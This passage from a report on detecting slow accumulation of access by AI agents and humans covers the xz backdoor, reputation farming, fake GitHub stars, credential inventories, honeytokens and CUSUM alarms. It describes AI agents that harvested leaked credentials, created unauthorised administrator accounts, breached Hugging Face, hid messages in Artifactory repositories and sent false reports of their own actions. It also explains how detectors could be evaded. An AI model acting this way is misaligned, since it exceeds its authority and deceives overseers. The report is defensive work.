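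A technical side effect, rather than suspicion of Jia Tan's record, exposed the attack. In response, GitHub suspended Jia Tan's account along with that of Collin, who was innocent, and took five days to restore Collin's.

### Which signs were visible beforehand?

*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) tests whether public records could have given warning. It compares xz with 19 other projects used by systemd, a core component of most Linux systems. Of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes to these projects on GitHub, 40 had added at least one of their own changes without anyone else's review. Nealon then kept only those who had done this within two years of their first contribution and had started no more than four years ago, and removed a few cases where the dates made no sense.

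That left four people. One was Jia Tan, who had started approving their own changes after ten months. The other three were innocent:

- One had taken over a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person.
- One was a long-standing contributor whose early work was under a different email address.
- One used a work email address from the same company as the project's maintainer.

A second search looked for people who had written over 5% of a project's changes while present for less than 20% of its history, and it also found four. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of the changes to xz in 12.5% of its lifetime. Only one other person appeared in both searches, the one who had met the previous maintainer.

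The first search could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, about 14 months before the backdoor. But Nealon designed both searches around this attack and chose a sample that contained it, so finding Jia Tan again is weak evidence that they would find the next attacker. The false alarms are more informative. The first search flagged three innocent people in 20 projects. At that rate, if one project in 10,000 had an attacker, it would flag about 1,500 innocent people for every attacker. Requiring a match in both searches would cut this to about 500. A more patient attacker could also outlast the time limits.

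Przymus and Durieux point to other signs, including rapid changes in Jia Tan's expertise and the unusual amount of time Jia Tan devoted to the project. They add that keen, skilled newcomers often show the same signs. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes turned out to be malicious. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) puts Jia Tan's total at over 500 patches across several projects. One early change to another project, libarchive, replaced a function with a less safe one, and the project accepted it without objection. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) says it is unclear whether this change was related to the backdoor.

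The most useful signs may be those that show an account gaining control over a project. Jia Tan wrote code and also took over the bug reports, the website, the announcements and the translations. An honest successor would do all of this too, but such transfers are rare enough for a project to check each one. The check could include the people calling for the transfer, who may be invented, like the second GitHub user in the AI Security Institute's test.

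### Kai Gritun's two weeks

The agent that called itself Kai Gritun did almost the opposite. In February 2026 its account proposed 103 changes to 95 projects in two weeks, according to Apostol, and 23 of its commits (recorded changes to code) ended up in 22 projects. The code was useful, and nobody has shown that the agent or its operator meant any harm. But the account's GitHub profile did not mention that it belonged to an AI agent.

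Jia Tan made a large share of one project's commits, whereas Kai Gritun had roughly one commit accepted per project. Nealon's searches would almost certainly miss Kai Gritun, because the account presumably couldn't approve its own changes and a single commit exceeds 5% of a project only if the project has fewer than 20 commits. A limit on how many new projects an account can approach in a fortnight would easily catch Kai Gritun, but not Jia Tan. It would also miss an agent that approached one project a week, which would get through the same 95 projects in under two years.

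A detector should probably flag Kai Gritun, provided the flag leads to a question and not a punishment. The account's pace shows fairly clearly that it is automated, and its profile didn't disclose this to maintainers, who might reasonably want to know. GitHub could ask who operates the account and label it as automated. Projects could keep the useful code but wait for an answer before giving the account any more power. A ban would require evidence of bad intent, which many small fixes don't provide. Nealon notes that open-source contributors can have good reasons to use an alias, but an operator can stay anonymous and still disclose that an agent does the work.

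Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool that made them instead of to a person, so that nobody builds up credibility they haven't earned. If GitHub had applied this rule to Kai Gritun, the record would have shown what the software could do without adding to its operator's credibility. But the rule depends on people admitting to automation or on someone detecting it.

### Credit for other people's work

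Some accounts build a record without doing any useful work. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warned maintainers about accounts that commented on or approved issues and proposed changes that were already closed, which can make it look as if the accounts contributed to the project. Solar Designer (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, passes on the warning but objects to its recommendation to lock old discussions, because late additions are sometimes very useful. A platform could instead leave these late approvals out of an account's record, since an approval that arrives after a project has accepted a change can't have affected the decision.

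The same message describes a trick involving Linux, whose developers accept changes by email and publish a copy of the code on GitHub. Someone submitted another developer's pending change through GitHub about two hours after the real submission. When the Linux developers accepted the original, GitHub automatically displayed the copy as merged too. The original author's name and the two submission times revealed the trick, but anyone who only counted merged changes would have missed these signs.

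OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant and one of the most popular projects on GitHub, had similar trouble. It gave contributors badges based on how many of their changes were merged, and maintainers treated the badges as a sign of trust. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the maintainer Vincent Koc recalls that people started copying other people's proposed changes to build credibility. The team then had to work out which version was the original.

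Submission times usually show which of two matching fixes came first, but they don't prove that the later contributor copied the earlier one. Some of OpenClaw's contributors ran automated systems that searched the project for problems and submitted hundreds of changes at once. Two unrelated agents that find the same bug could easily write nearly the same fix, especially if they use the same model. An account that repeatedly submits fixes matching earlier ones is much better evidence of farming than a single match.

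### Six million suspicious stars

GitHub users can star a project, and many people use the number of stars to judge whether it is worth using. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for signs that someone had bought them. Its program, StarScout, looks for two patterns.

StarScout looks for two patterns of suspicious starring. The first is an account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. StarScout ignores this pattern unless a project has at least 50 such stars, since sellers usually offer 50 or more at a time. The second is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least half the group starring each project within a 30-day period. Sellers find this pattern hard to avoid because they promise delivery by a certain date.

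StarScout found about 6 million suspicious stars, or 1.8% of the total. But innocent people sometimes open an account, star one project and never return, and fake accounts star famous projects to look normal. For this reason, He and colleagues kept only projects that had at least one month with more than 50 suspicious stars, making up more than half of that month's stars, and where suspicious stars were more than a tenth of the project's stars overall. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

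In a test on a known campaign that spread malware through GitHub, StarScout found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. Nobody knows its precision, because there is no direct way to tell whether a star is fake. The indirect evidence is that 90% of flagged projects and 57% of flagged accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of projects and 3.5% of accounts in random samples. The extra filter seems to matter a lot. Only 14% of all the projects that StarScout found through single-use accounts had disappeared, compared with 79% of those that remained after filtering.

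The findings are still not strong enough to justify punishing anyone. He et al. point out that even at 99% precision, roughly 180 of the flagged projects would be innocent, and that a platform would normally want private evidence, such as IP addresses, before acting.

Most of these campaigns were also brief, with about 84% of the flagged projects active for less than ten days. Many of the projects seem to have existed to trick people into downloading malware. The accounts are more relevant to slow accumulation, because those in the coordinated groups often stayed active for as long as ordinary users, and a brief campaign can rely on them.

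Buying stars attracted real attention for less than two months, after which the fake stars became a liability. Stars also indicate only a project's popularity and give its owner no rights over anyone else's code. An attacker could use them to look impressive when asking to help maintain an important project, as He and colleagues warn, but the maintainers would still have to agree.

### Scores and personal endorsements

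GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* reports that some maintainers now build their own tools to score contributors' reputations. A simple invented formula shows what can go wrong. Suppose *mᵢ* is the number of changes that project *i* has accepted from someone, and the person's score is

score = Σ log₂(1 + mᵢ)

where the sum covers every project. The logarithm gives less credit for each further change to the same project, so that a contributor can't get a high score by correcting hundreds of typing errors in one place.

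| Contributor | Accepted changes | Score over all projects | Highest score in one project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Specialist | 23, all in one project | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Kai Gritun | 23 in 22 projects | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| Jia Tan | About 500 in xz | At least 9.0 | 9.0 |

Kai Gritun's overall score is far higher than that of a specialist who has made the same number of changes, because its work is spread thinly across projects. Counting only work on the project in question solves this problem, but then Jia Tan scores highest, because the score rises with the amount of accepted work. Such a score can help a busy maintainer find the proposals most likely to be good, but it can't identify a patient attacker.

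Vouch, a system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for someone before they can contribute to a project. This should stop most mass submissions, since an agent can't approach 95 projects in two weeks if it needs an endorsement at each one. It also prevents a group of fake accounts from vouching for one another, at least until one of them becomes a maintainer.

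Endorsement would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had Collin's sincere support by the middle of 2022. A maintainer can honestly vouch for the quality of someone's work without knowing who they are. Endorsed accounts can also change hands, like the aged accounts that shops already sell. An endorsement should therefore expire, and it would mean more if it recorded what the maintainer knew, for example "we have met and I know her employer" or "I have accepted ten of his patches".

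GitHub suggests giving contributors more visible credit for sorting bug reports and improving documentation, and treating this work as a sign of trust. This would be fairer to people who don't write code, but the xz case is a reason for caution. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan's largest contributions were to documentation and translations. Jia Tan probably produced many of the translations with automatic tools, in languages they didn't know. This kind of work builds a regular record and attracts little scrutiny, and agents can now do it for very little money. Projects can thank people for this work without counting it when they decide who can publish releases.

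### Edit counts and AI commenters

Wikipedia has long dealt with people who farm its permissions. Its guideline on gaming the system gives the example of a new editor who makes ten meaningless edits to gain basic trust and then makes controversial changes to articles that newcomers can't edit. Others do this on a larger scale to edit the most contested topics, which in 2021 required 500 edits and 30 days.

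The change in behaviour after the threshold isn't suspicious by itself, because every honest editor's first change to a protected article also comes after they qualify. Earlier edits that had no value to anyone are better evidence. Even then, the guideline says not to treat such activity as proof of bad intent and recommends starting with a warning. An agent could weaken this evidence by making 500 small but real improvements, which would still benefit Wikipedia.

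Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some invented personal experiences, such as having survived sexual assault. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment only when the researchers told them. This is evidence of how hard such accounts are to notice, but it is not a case of slow accumulation, because the researchers used the accounts to try to change people's minds and had no plan to use the accounts' standing later.

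Accounts can also keep their reputation and powers after their owners lose interest in them. The *Arbitration report* (2021) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, describes an administrator with over 290,000 edits since 2006 who had been almost inactive for years. In November 2021, someone obtained the account's login details and used it to post a highly offensive edit. Removing unused powers would have limited what the intruder could do, without requiring anyone to judge the owner's character.

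### The candidate who was 123 to 1 ahead

In October 2021 an editor called Eostrix asked to become a Wikipedia administrator, who can block users and delete pages. The archived discussion, *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021), shows 123 votes in favour and one against. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the elected body that handles the site's most serious disputes, then blocked the account after concluding that it belonged to Icewhiz, a banned user.

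The account had made about 22,000 edits in two years. Most supporters mentioned good experiences with Eostrix, sensible answers to questions or the reputation of its two nominators. The one editor who voted against said Eostrix had written too few articles. A neutral voter came closer to a relevant doubt by pointing out that Eostrix had never been in a real dispute over an article's content. Another editor replied that bland people make good administrators. Like a fraudulent borrower who never misses a payment, Eostrix had a cleaner record than many honest people.

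*The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee member's long-running suspicion raised the alarm. The committee was not unanimous, and it published little or no evidence. Someone claiming to be Eostrix denied the accusation, while Icewhiz would neither confirm nor deny it. Members of an outside discussion site claimed that both accounts wrote "all be it" for "albeit". If one editor in 1,000 made that mistake, 40 of every 40,000 would share it, so it could support an existing suspicion but would be a poor basis for a new one.

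The Signpost (2019) reports that Wikipedia banned Icewhiz on 1 October 2019, and the nomination implies that Eostrix registered about two weeks later. This timing is consistent with a link between the accounts, but it is weak evidence because many other people joined Wikipedia that month.

If the committee was right, it caught a patient controller shortly before the account could have gained an administrator's powers. The Signpost describes the block as coming five days into the candidacy, but the first vote was on 17 October, so voting had been open for less than three days. The account's reputation had already had some effect by then. Eostrix had enough standing to influence which articles Wikipedia deleted, and admitted in answer to a question that one argument over a deletion had ended with a well-meaning editor losing their temper and getting blocked.

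Some editors suggested checking the IP addresses of all future candidates. Others objected that this would invade privacy and would not have exposed Eostrix. The better compromise may be to let a committee examine private evidence when someone has a specific suspicion, but then no one else can judge whether the accusation was fair.

### Judging the work instead of the person

Since good records are easy to farm and hard to interpret, projects could try to ignore who contributors are and examine only what they submit. OpenClaw's maintainers have moved in this direction by asking contributors for test results, screenshots and their conversations with their AI agents. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, says that nobody cares who wrote the code, "but we care if you actually thought about this feature".

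This approach is easier on newcomers. Many of the first-time contributions OpenClaw accepted came from non-developers who had used an agent to fix a problem of their own. A reputation score would have ranked them near the bottom, and an endorsement system might have kept them out. GitHub acknowledges that its new restrictions, which let projects accept proposals only from existing collaborators or from nobody, can do the most harm to first-time contributors acting in good faith. Xz needed help from strangers, and a project that turns them all away may end up with one exhausted maintainer, which is part of what made xz vulnerable.

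Judging the work is also safer, as long as someone actually checks it. An agent can produce a convincing explanation or screenshot as easily as code, so maintainers should give more weight to tests they run themselves. Checking also takes time. GitHub reports that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports after a flood of AI-generated ones that each took hours to check. Projects with too many submissions will have to use reputation somewhere. They can fairly safely use it to decide what to read first, as long as they still read each submission before accepting it.

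Part of the xz attack was in the release package that Jia Tan published and not in the public source code, so reviewing contributions would not have been enough to protect the project. Code reviewers may never see privileged actions such as publishing a release, changing a contact address or moving a website. Projects can require a second person to approve these actions, however much they trust the person taking them, and can check automatically that a release matches its source. Arch Linux, another Linux system, switched to building xz directly from the public code on the day Freund reported the backdoor.

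However, a project can only require a second approver if it has one. One of the innocent people in Nealon's study had added 43 changes without review, compared with Jia Tan's 24, probably because small projects often have nobody else to ask. Xz now has a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor who volunteered after the attack.

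## Tracking the credentials and permissions an agent holds

An open-source project can judge an agent only by its work and public record, but the agent's operator issued many of the agent's credentials and can keep a list of them. If the operator also records what each one is for, it can find excess (assets the task doesn't need) without guessing what the agent intends.

### What an inventory records

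Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend a simple form of tracking, in which operators keep a trusted registry of agents and their authorised roles. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises them to regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and to refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

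To detect accumulation, the operator has to list what each agent holds. Each entry needs the issuer, who can cancel the asset, as well as the asset's purpose, the task that justifies it, and the dates of acquisition, last use and expiry. The entry lists the task separately because a task such as "publish version 4.2" ends, while a purpose such as "publish releases" does not.

The agent shouldn't fill in the entries itself, because *Instrumental Choices* showed that agents' reports of their own actions can be false. The person who approved an asset should record its purpose, and the date of last use should come from the issuer's logs. The guidance also recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs.

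### Four weeks of one agent's holdings

Suppose a company's agent has three standing tasks: fixing bugs, running weekly tests and answering bug reports. It starts with three assets. By day 28 it has eight, though its standing tasks haven't changed.

| Asset | Issuer | Purpose | Task | Acquired | Last used | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | Company | Receive notifications | All three | Before day 1 | Day 28 | Never |
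| Token for two code repositories | Code host | Submit fixes | Bug fixes | Before day 1 | Day 28 | Day 60 |
| Test-server key | Company | Run tests | Weekly tests | Before day 1 | Day 26 | Day 60 |
| Read-only cloud key | Company | Read server logs | One slow test | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 34 |
| Token for all repositories | Code host | "Backup" | None given | Day 9 | Never | Never |
| Publishing token | Package registry | Publish releases | One urgent release | Day 13 | Day 13 | Never |
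| Chat account | Company | Ask staff about bugs | Bug reports | Day 16 | Day 27 | Day 60 |
| Administrator role on test server | Company | Repair an update | One repair | Day 22 | Day 22 | Never |

The token for all repositories is the first credential to ask about, because the agent has never used it, no task requires it, and it covers far more than the agent's existing token. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an engineer who created it in advance and forgot to say why.

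The agent had good reasons to hold the publishing token and the administrator role, but those reasons no longer apply, so the operator can revoke both without accusing anyone. The agent doesn't need the cloud key either, but the key can do little harm before it expires. The chat account is new, but the agent uses it for a standing task.

The administrator role is more urgent than the cloud key, although it has been surplus for only six days and the key for 23, the longest of any item. Sorting the surplus items by age would therefore give the wrong priorities. The operator should also look for dangerous combinations. With the publishing token and the token for all repositories, the agent could change any of the company's code and release it without anyone else's help. Eight assets make only 28 pairs, so a program can easily check them against a list of pairs that no agent should hold.

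OpenAI reports that on 26 June its agents created two administrator accounts on Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. Responders found evidence of an unauthorised account on 5 July, while investigating why the service had gone down. If someone had been checking the results, a daily comparison of administrator accounts against an approved list could have exposed the two accounts more than a week earlier.

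### What the inventory misses

The inventory leaves out accounts that the agent opened elsewhere. However, most services ask new users to confirm an email address, so the operator can log confirmation messages sent to the agent's mailbox and the agent's visits to sign-up pages. If a second code-hosting site sends a confirmation message on day 18 and the inventory has no matching entry, someone should find out why. The message doesn't prove that the agent signed up, because anyone can type the agent's address into a form.

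An agent with an outside mailbox would receive account confirmation emails there. Mythos 5 used a free email service to register on PyPI, and an operator watching only its own mail server would have missed the confirmation. A record of outgoing web traffic might still show the visit to the email provider. If an agent shares an employee's inbox, the operator can limit logging to the sender, subject and time, which are usually enough to identify a confirmation.

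Notes left for later runs are harder to list, because an agent can put them in places not meant for notes. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. The inventory should therefore include every place the agent can write to that persists after a run ends. An automatic scan can find text that looks like a key, but may miss an encrypted key or an ordinary sentence that explains where to find one.

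Goodwill doesn't appear in the inventory either, except where it has led to a formal role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation checks only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. An inventory would list the agent's payment rights but not that other agents relied on it. The operator could track how often people or other agents reject the agent's requests, though a falling rate might mean either that the agent has improved or that nobody is checking any more.

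### Credentials gathered in the Hugging Face intrusion

In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents collected credentials that OpenAI had never issued to them. The main ones appear in OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 18:14 | A leaked login for another company's storage service, from a public archive |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 working Hugging Face user tokens, from a public dataset |
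| 11 July, 05:04 | Hugging Face production and cloud credentials, shared on the agents' message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud environments, code repositories and staff messaging system |

It took about 19 hours to get from the user tokens to production credentials that other agents could use. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They used one to relay traffic and stage material, used another to store data, and only read from the other two.

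Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion by running AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI models had blocked the company's requests because the log was full of real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

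A later and more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour. Many of the records came from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then matched them with records from its own systems.

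The investigators were in effect building an inventory after the event, which they could do because the agents had left detailed logs on a machine that Hugging Face could reach. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face recovered, and the number of others is unknown. An agent that gathered one credential a month would leave far fewer records, and an operator might delete the earliest before anyone looked.

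### Credentials that expire

If credentials expire by default, the operator doesn't have to remember to cancel each one. The six agencies recommend short-lived credentials, according to CyberScoop. They also say agents shouldn't pass on authority without approval, an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom. In September, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

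If a key lasts *L* days and the system renews it only while the task is open, the key stays valid for at most *L* days after the task ends, and for about *L*/2 days on average. That average is about 45 days for a 90-day key and 12 hours for a one-day key. But if the system renews keys without checking whether the task is still open, even a one-day key can stay valid for years.

The Arrakis figures on idle agents suggest that many operators leave agents' access in place after a task ends. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained some Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year.

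Tying expiry to a task is difficult when nobody can predict what the task will require. In February, NIST asked for advice on this problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The draft also discusses SCIM, an existing standard that could create and remove an agent's identity across many systems at once. The draft received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In October, NIST published a set of principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

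If a key expires in the middle of a job, it blocks the agent's approved route, and blocked agents in *Instrumental Choices* were much more likely to take forbidden shortcuts. An operator should therefore warn the agent before a key expires and give it an approved way to ask for more time.

Short-lived tokens also offer little protection if an agent obtains the key that signs them, because the agent can then make new ones, as agents did in the July incident. The operator then has to replace the signing key, since cancelling individual tokens isn't enough.

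### Honeytokens

A *honeytoken* is a fake credential planted so that any use of it raises an alarm. It should be somewhere the agent has no reason to look, so that an honest agent will rarely try it. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, a category that could include honeytokens. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend building *honeypots*, whole decoy systems that attract malicious agents so that defenders can study them.

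Honeytokens are better at detecting agents that test the credentials they find than agents that quietly store them. Suppose two of the 20 keys in a neglected folder are fake and trigger an alarm when used. An agent that tries five keys at random has about a 45% chance of using at least one fake (1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19)), and an agent that tries all 20 will trigger the alarm. An agent that copies the folder and doesn't use the keys won't trigger it.

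The agent that found the 14 Hugging Face tokens checked that their accounts could write to the site. A decoy among the tokens could have set off an alarm about 19 hours before the production credentials appeared on the message board. But the tokens were in a public dataset, where anyone might find and try them, so the alarm would have been weaker evidence than one from a decoy in a private folder.

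### Alarms from ordinary coding agents

Security software already watches for programs that read stored passwords or set themselves to restart after a reboot. Attackers do both, but so do ordinary coding agents. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* analyses a week of alarms from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. Rules about access to credentials produced 56.2% of the alarms in which something started by an AI agent was blocked, counted by the number of machines affected.

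Many of these came from harmless work. For example, a popular add-on for controlling a web browser decrypts saved browser data, as a password thief would. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website, and when the security software blocked one method, Codex switched to another. Sophos notes that such persistence used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now routinely show it too.

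In security, *persistence* also means a change that lets a program survive a restart or keep its access. The coding tool Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and security software blocked it. The script's name suggested it would launch an application called EZConvert, but Sophos couldn't see the contents and so couldn't confirm the purpose. This is the only example of persistence that Sophos gives, and the category made up less than 4.1% of the blocked activity.

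These figures are shares of all alarms, so they don't measure how often a coding agent triggers one, but they suggest that an operator can't treat every such alarm as a sign of stockpiling. In the Cursor case, the operator could ask whether the user wanted EZConvert to start automatically. When an agent reads a password, the operator could check a week later whether the agent still has it.

The same problem affects honeytokens. If an operator hid a fake password among those saved in a browser, the browser add-on might decrypt it along with the rest. The alarm should therefore go off when someone tries to log in with the password, not when a program reads it.

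### Agent identifiers

Other platforms can't see the operator's inventory. An *agent identifier*, a verifiable label that ties an agent's actions to the agent and its operator, would give them some of the same information.

Either the operator or the company that provides the agent could issue the identifier as a signed certificate that links the agent to a cryptographic key. The agent signs each request with that key. The platform checks the signatures on the certificate and the request, and confirms that the issuer hasn't cancelled the certificate. This shows who is responsible for the agent, but not whether the agent is behaving well. Anyone who steals the key can also impersonate the agent.

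A platform can see that 20 accounts have the same controller if their certificates name the operator, but the accounts may look unrelated if the certificates name only the agents. Different platforms can link an agent's accounts only if the agent shows them all the same identifier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with critical infrastructure and preparing institutions that can compare identifiers across organisations. They also want governments to agree on common standards before companies commit to incompatible ones.

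An agent can avoid all this by signing up as a person, as the agent in AISI's test did when it invented the identity Lena Brandt. It then has no identifier for the platform to compare, which isn't suspicious because human users don't have one either. NIST's project won't solve this soon, since Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources out of its initial scope.

Identifiers can still help indirectly. Suppose 1,000 accounts on a platform look automated and ten of them are malicious. If 90% of the honest accounts adopt identifiers and the malicious ones don't, 109 accounts remain unlabelled. About 9% of those are malicious, compared with 1% of the original group. That share is far too low to justify bans, but investigators have many fewer accounts to check.

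### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* lets someone prove that they are a real person without revealing who they are. A government, bank or other trusted body checks that the applicant exists and doesn't already have a credential from it. That body serves as the trusted authority that Douceur showed was necessary, and the credential closely resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier.

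In a typical design, the credential contains a secret *k* that stays on the person's device. When the person joins a platform, the device computes a pseudonym

P = F(k, platform name)

where *F* is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The device also proves that *k* belongs to a valid credential, without revealing *k*. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one platform, so a second account there is obvious. On another platform the pseudonym is different, and the two platforms can't tell that it belongs to the same person.

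This would make large groups of fake accounts much more expensive. M's scheme had 2,256 accounts on MuleRun, and each would have needed a different person's credential. If people rented out their credentials for $5 each (an invented price), the scheme would have had to pay $11,280. A controller who needed only one account could use their own credential for free. If the platform accepted credentials from three issuers, one person might be able to open three accounts.

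The invented maintenance agent would hardly be affected, because it has only one account on each service. Its controller could lend it a credential, and the separate pseudonyms would keep the code host and the former customer from connecting its activities. In the xz case, Jia Tan could have passed the check if a real person was behind the account. If one person was running all the accounts that pressured Lasse Collin, requiring credentials on the project's mailing list might have made that harder.

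An agent without a credential would remain unlinked, just as it would without an agent identifier. A platform could limit what accounts with neither can do. This wouldn't reveal who controls those accounts, but it would make avoiding both schemes less useful.

### Privacy objections and replies

One objection is that an issuer and a platform could combine their records to identify someone. The cryptography is meant to prevent this, because the issuer never sees the pseudonym and the platform never learns the person's name. But the protection depends on correct software and is weaker if few people have credentials. If an issuer has only 40 members and one of them joins a small forum, the other members may be able to guess who it is.

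Personhood credentials could also exclude people who lack documents or distrust the government. Allowing several issuers would help, but each additional issuer may let one person open another account. A platform has to decide how many duplicate accounts it will tolerate to avoid turning honest people away.

People also have good reasons for having two accounts. For example, an employee may want to report wrongdoing without using the account that colleagues know. A platform could allow several accounts per credential, or ask for a credential only before it grants a significant power, such as publishing software. Under the second option, most users would not need a credential, although a platform that has built the system may be tempted to require one for everything.

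The hardest conflict between privacy and detection is over linking accounts across platforms. Using a different pseudonym on each service protects people from tracking, but it also hides slow accumulation spread over many services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend both comparing agent identifiers across organisations and investing in privacy-protecting technology. One way to combine the two would be to keep an agent's identifiers separate by default and let an independent body link them given specific evidence of abuse.

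Companies have a weaker claim to this protection than individuals. A business that sends agents into other organisations' systems can reasonably be expected to identify itself, as its employees would. But linking the accounts of a personal assistant that books its user's medical appointments could reveal as much about the user as linking the user's own accounts.

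## Deciding from weak evidence that builds up slowly

Nearly every sign of accumulation has an innocent explanation, so an operator or platform has to decide how much weak evidence is enough to act on and what action it justifies.

### A hundred guilty accounts in a million

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are guilty. A detector catches 90% of the guilty accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 90 / 1,090, or about 8%.

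Catching all 100 guilty accounts would raise the detector's precision only slightly, to 9%. Reducing the share of innocent accounts it wrongly flags to 0.01% would raise its precision to 47%.

Overlooking this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 innocent records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms. These figures are based on assumptions about a typical network, not on measurements.

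Axelsson had in mind attacks by intruders whom the defender has not been able to watch beforehand. When accumulation is slow, a platform can watch the same account for months and combine evidence from different weeks. In the example, the odds that an account is guilty start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 900 times as likely for a guilty account as for an innocent one (0.9 / 0.001), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 11. A second sign, 11 times as common among guilty accounts, would make the odds about even, but only if it is independent of the first. An unfamiliar device and an unfamiliar internet address may not be independent, because both can appear when someone buys a laptop on holiday.

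### Adding up the evidence week by week

The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, applies this reasoning to a stream of observations. Each week it compares how probable the observation is at a suspect rate of activity with how probable it is at the normal rate. The logarithm of that ratio is the week's score, and the test adds it to a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + ln(P_suspect / P_normal))

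When the total reaches a threshold *h*, the test raises an alarm.

Suppose an email provider hosts mailboxes for agents and counts the new accounts that each mailbox is used to open on other services. The normal rate is 0.2 a week, about ten a year, and the suspect rate is 0.5. If sign-ups happen independently at a steady average rate, the score for a week with *x* sign-ups is

x ln(0.5 / 0.2) − (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.916x − 0.3

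| Week | New accounts | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | +1.53 | 1.53 |
| 7 | 1 | +0.62 | 2.15 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.30 | 1.85 |

With *h* = ln 1000, or about 6.9, this mailbox is still far from an alarm.

The floor at zero stops a controller from building up a negative total through good behaviour. Without it, a mailbox that behaved normally for two years would reach a total of about −12. If it then switched to the suspect rate, the alarm would take about 120 weeks on average, compared with about 44 with the floor.

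The expected delay of 44 weeks is the threshold divided by the average weekly score at the suspect rate, 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.3 = 0.158. For a suspect rate of 0.35, the scores change and their average falls to 0.046, so the expected delay is roughly 150 weeks. Halving the excess over the normal rate more than triples the wait. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial on such tests, derives this formula as an approximation for high thresholds. It also reports a proof that no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

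A threshold of ln 1000 guarantees that an innocent mailbox will go at least 1,000 weeks on average before a false alarm, so a million mailboxes could produce up to about 1,000 false alarms a week. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* explains that the wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so the average wait is enough to estimate the weekly risk. A closer calculation for this example gives an average wait of about 15,000 weeks, or about 65 false alarms a week across the million mailboxes.

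Raising the threshold is worthwhile here. At *h* = ln 1,000,000, the expected delay doubles to about 87 weeks, but false alarms become 1,000 times rarer, falling to three or four a year.

### When the normal rate is wrong

That trade-off depends on every innocent mailbox having the same known rate. Suppose that 1% of them open 0.5 accounts a week for good reasons, perhaps because their agents are used to compare online services. The test will flag those 10,000 mailboxes as reliably as the 100 guilty ones, and precision will end up near 1%. No threshold can fix this, because more data only makes the provider more certain that the rate is high. The provider needs a separate baseline for each kind of work, or an explanation from the operator.

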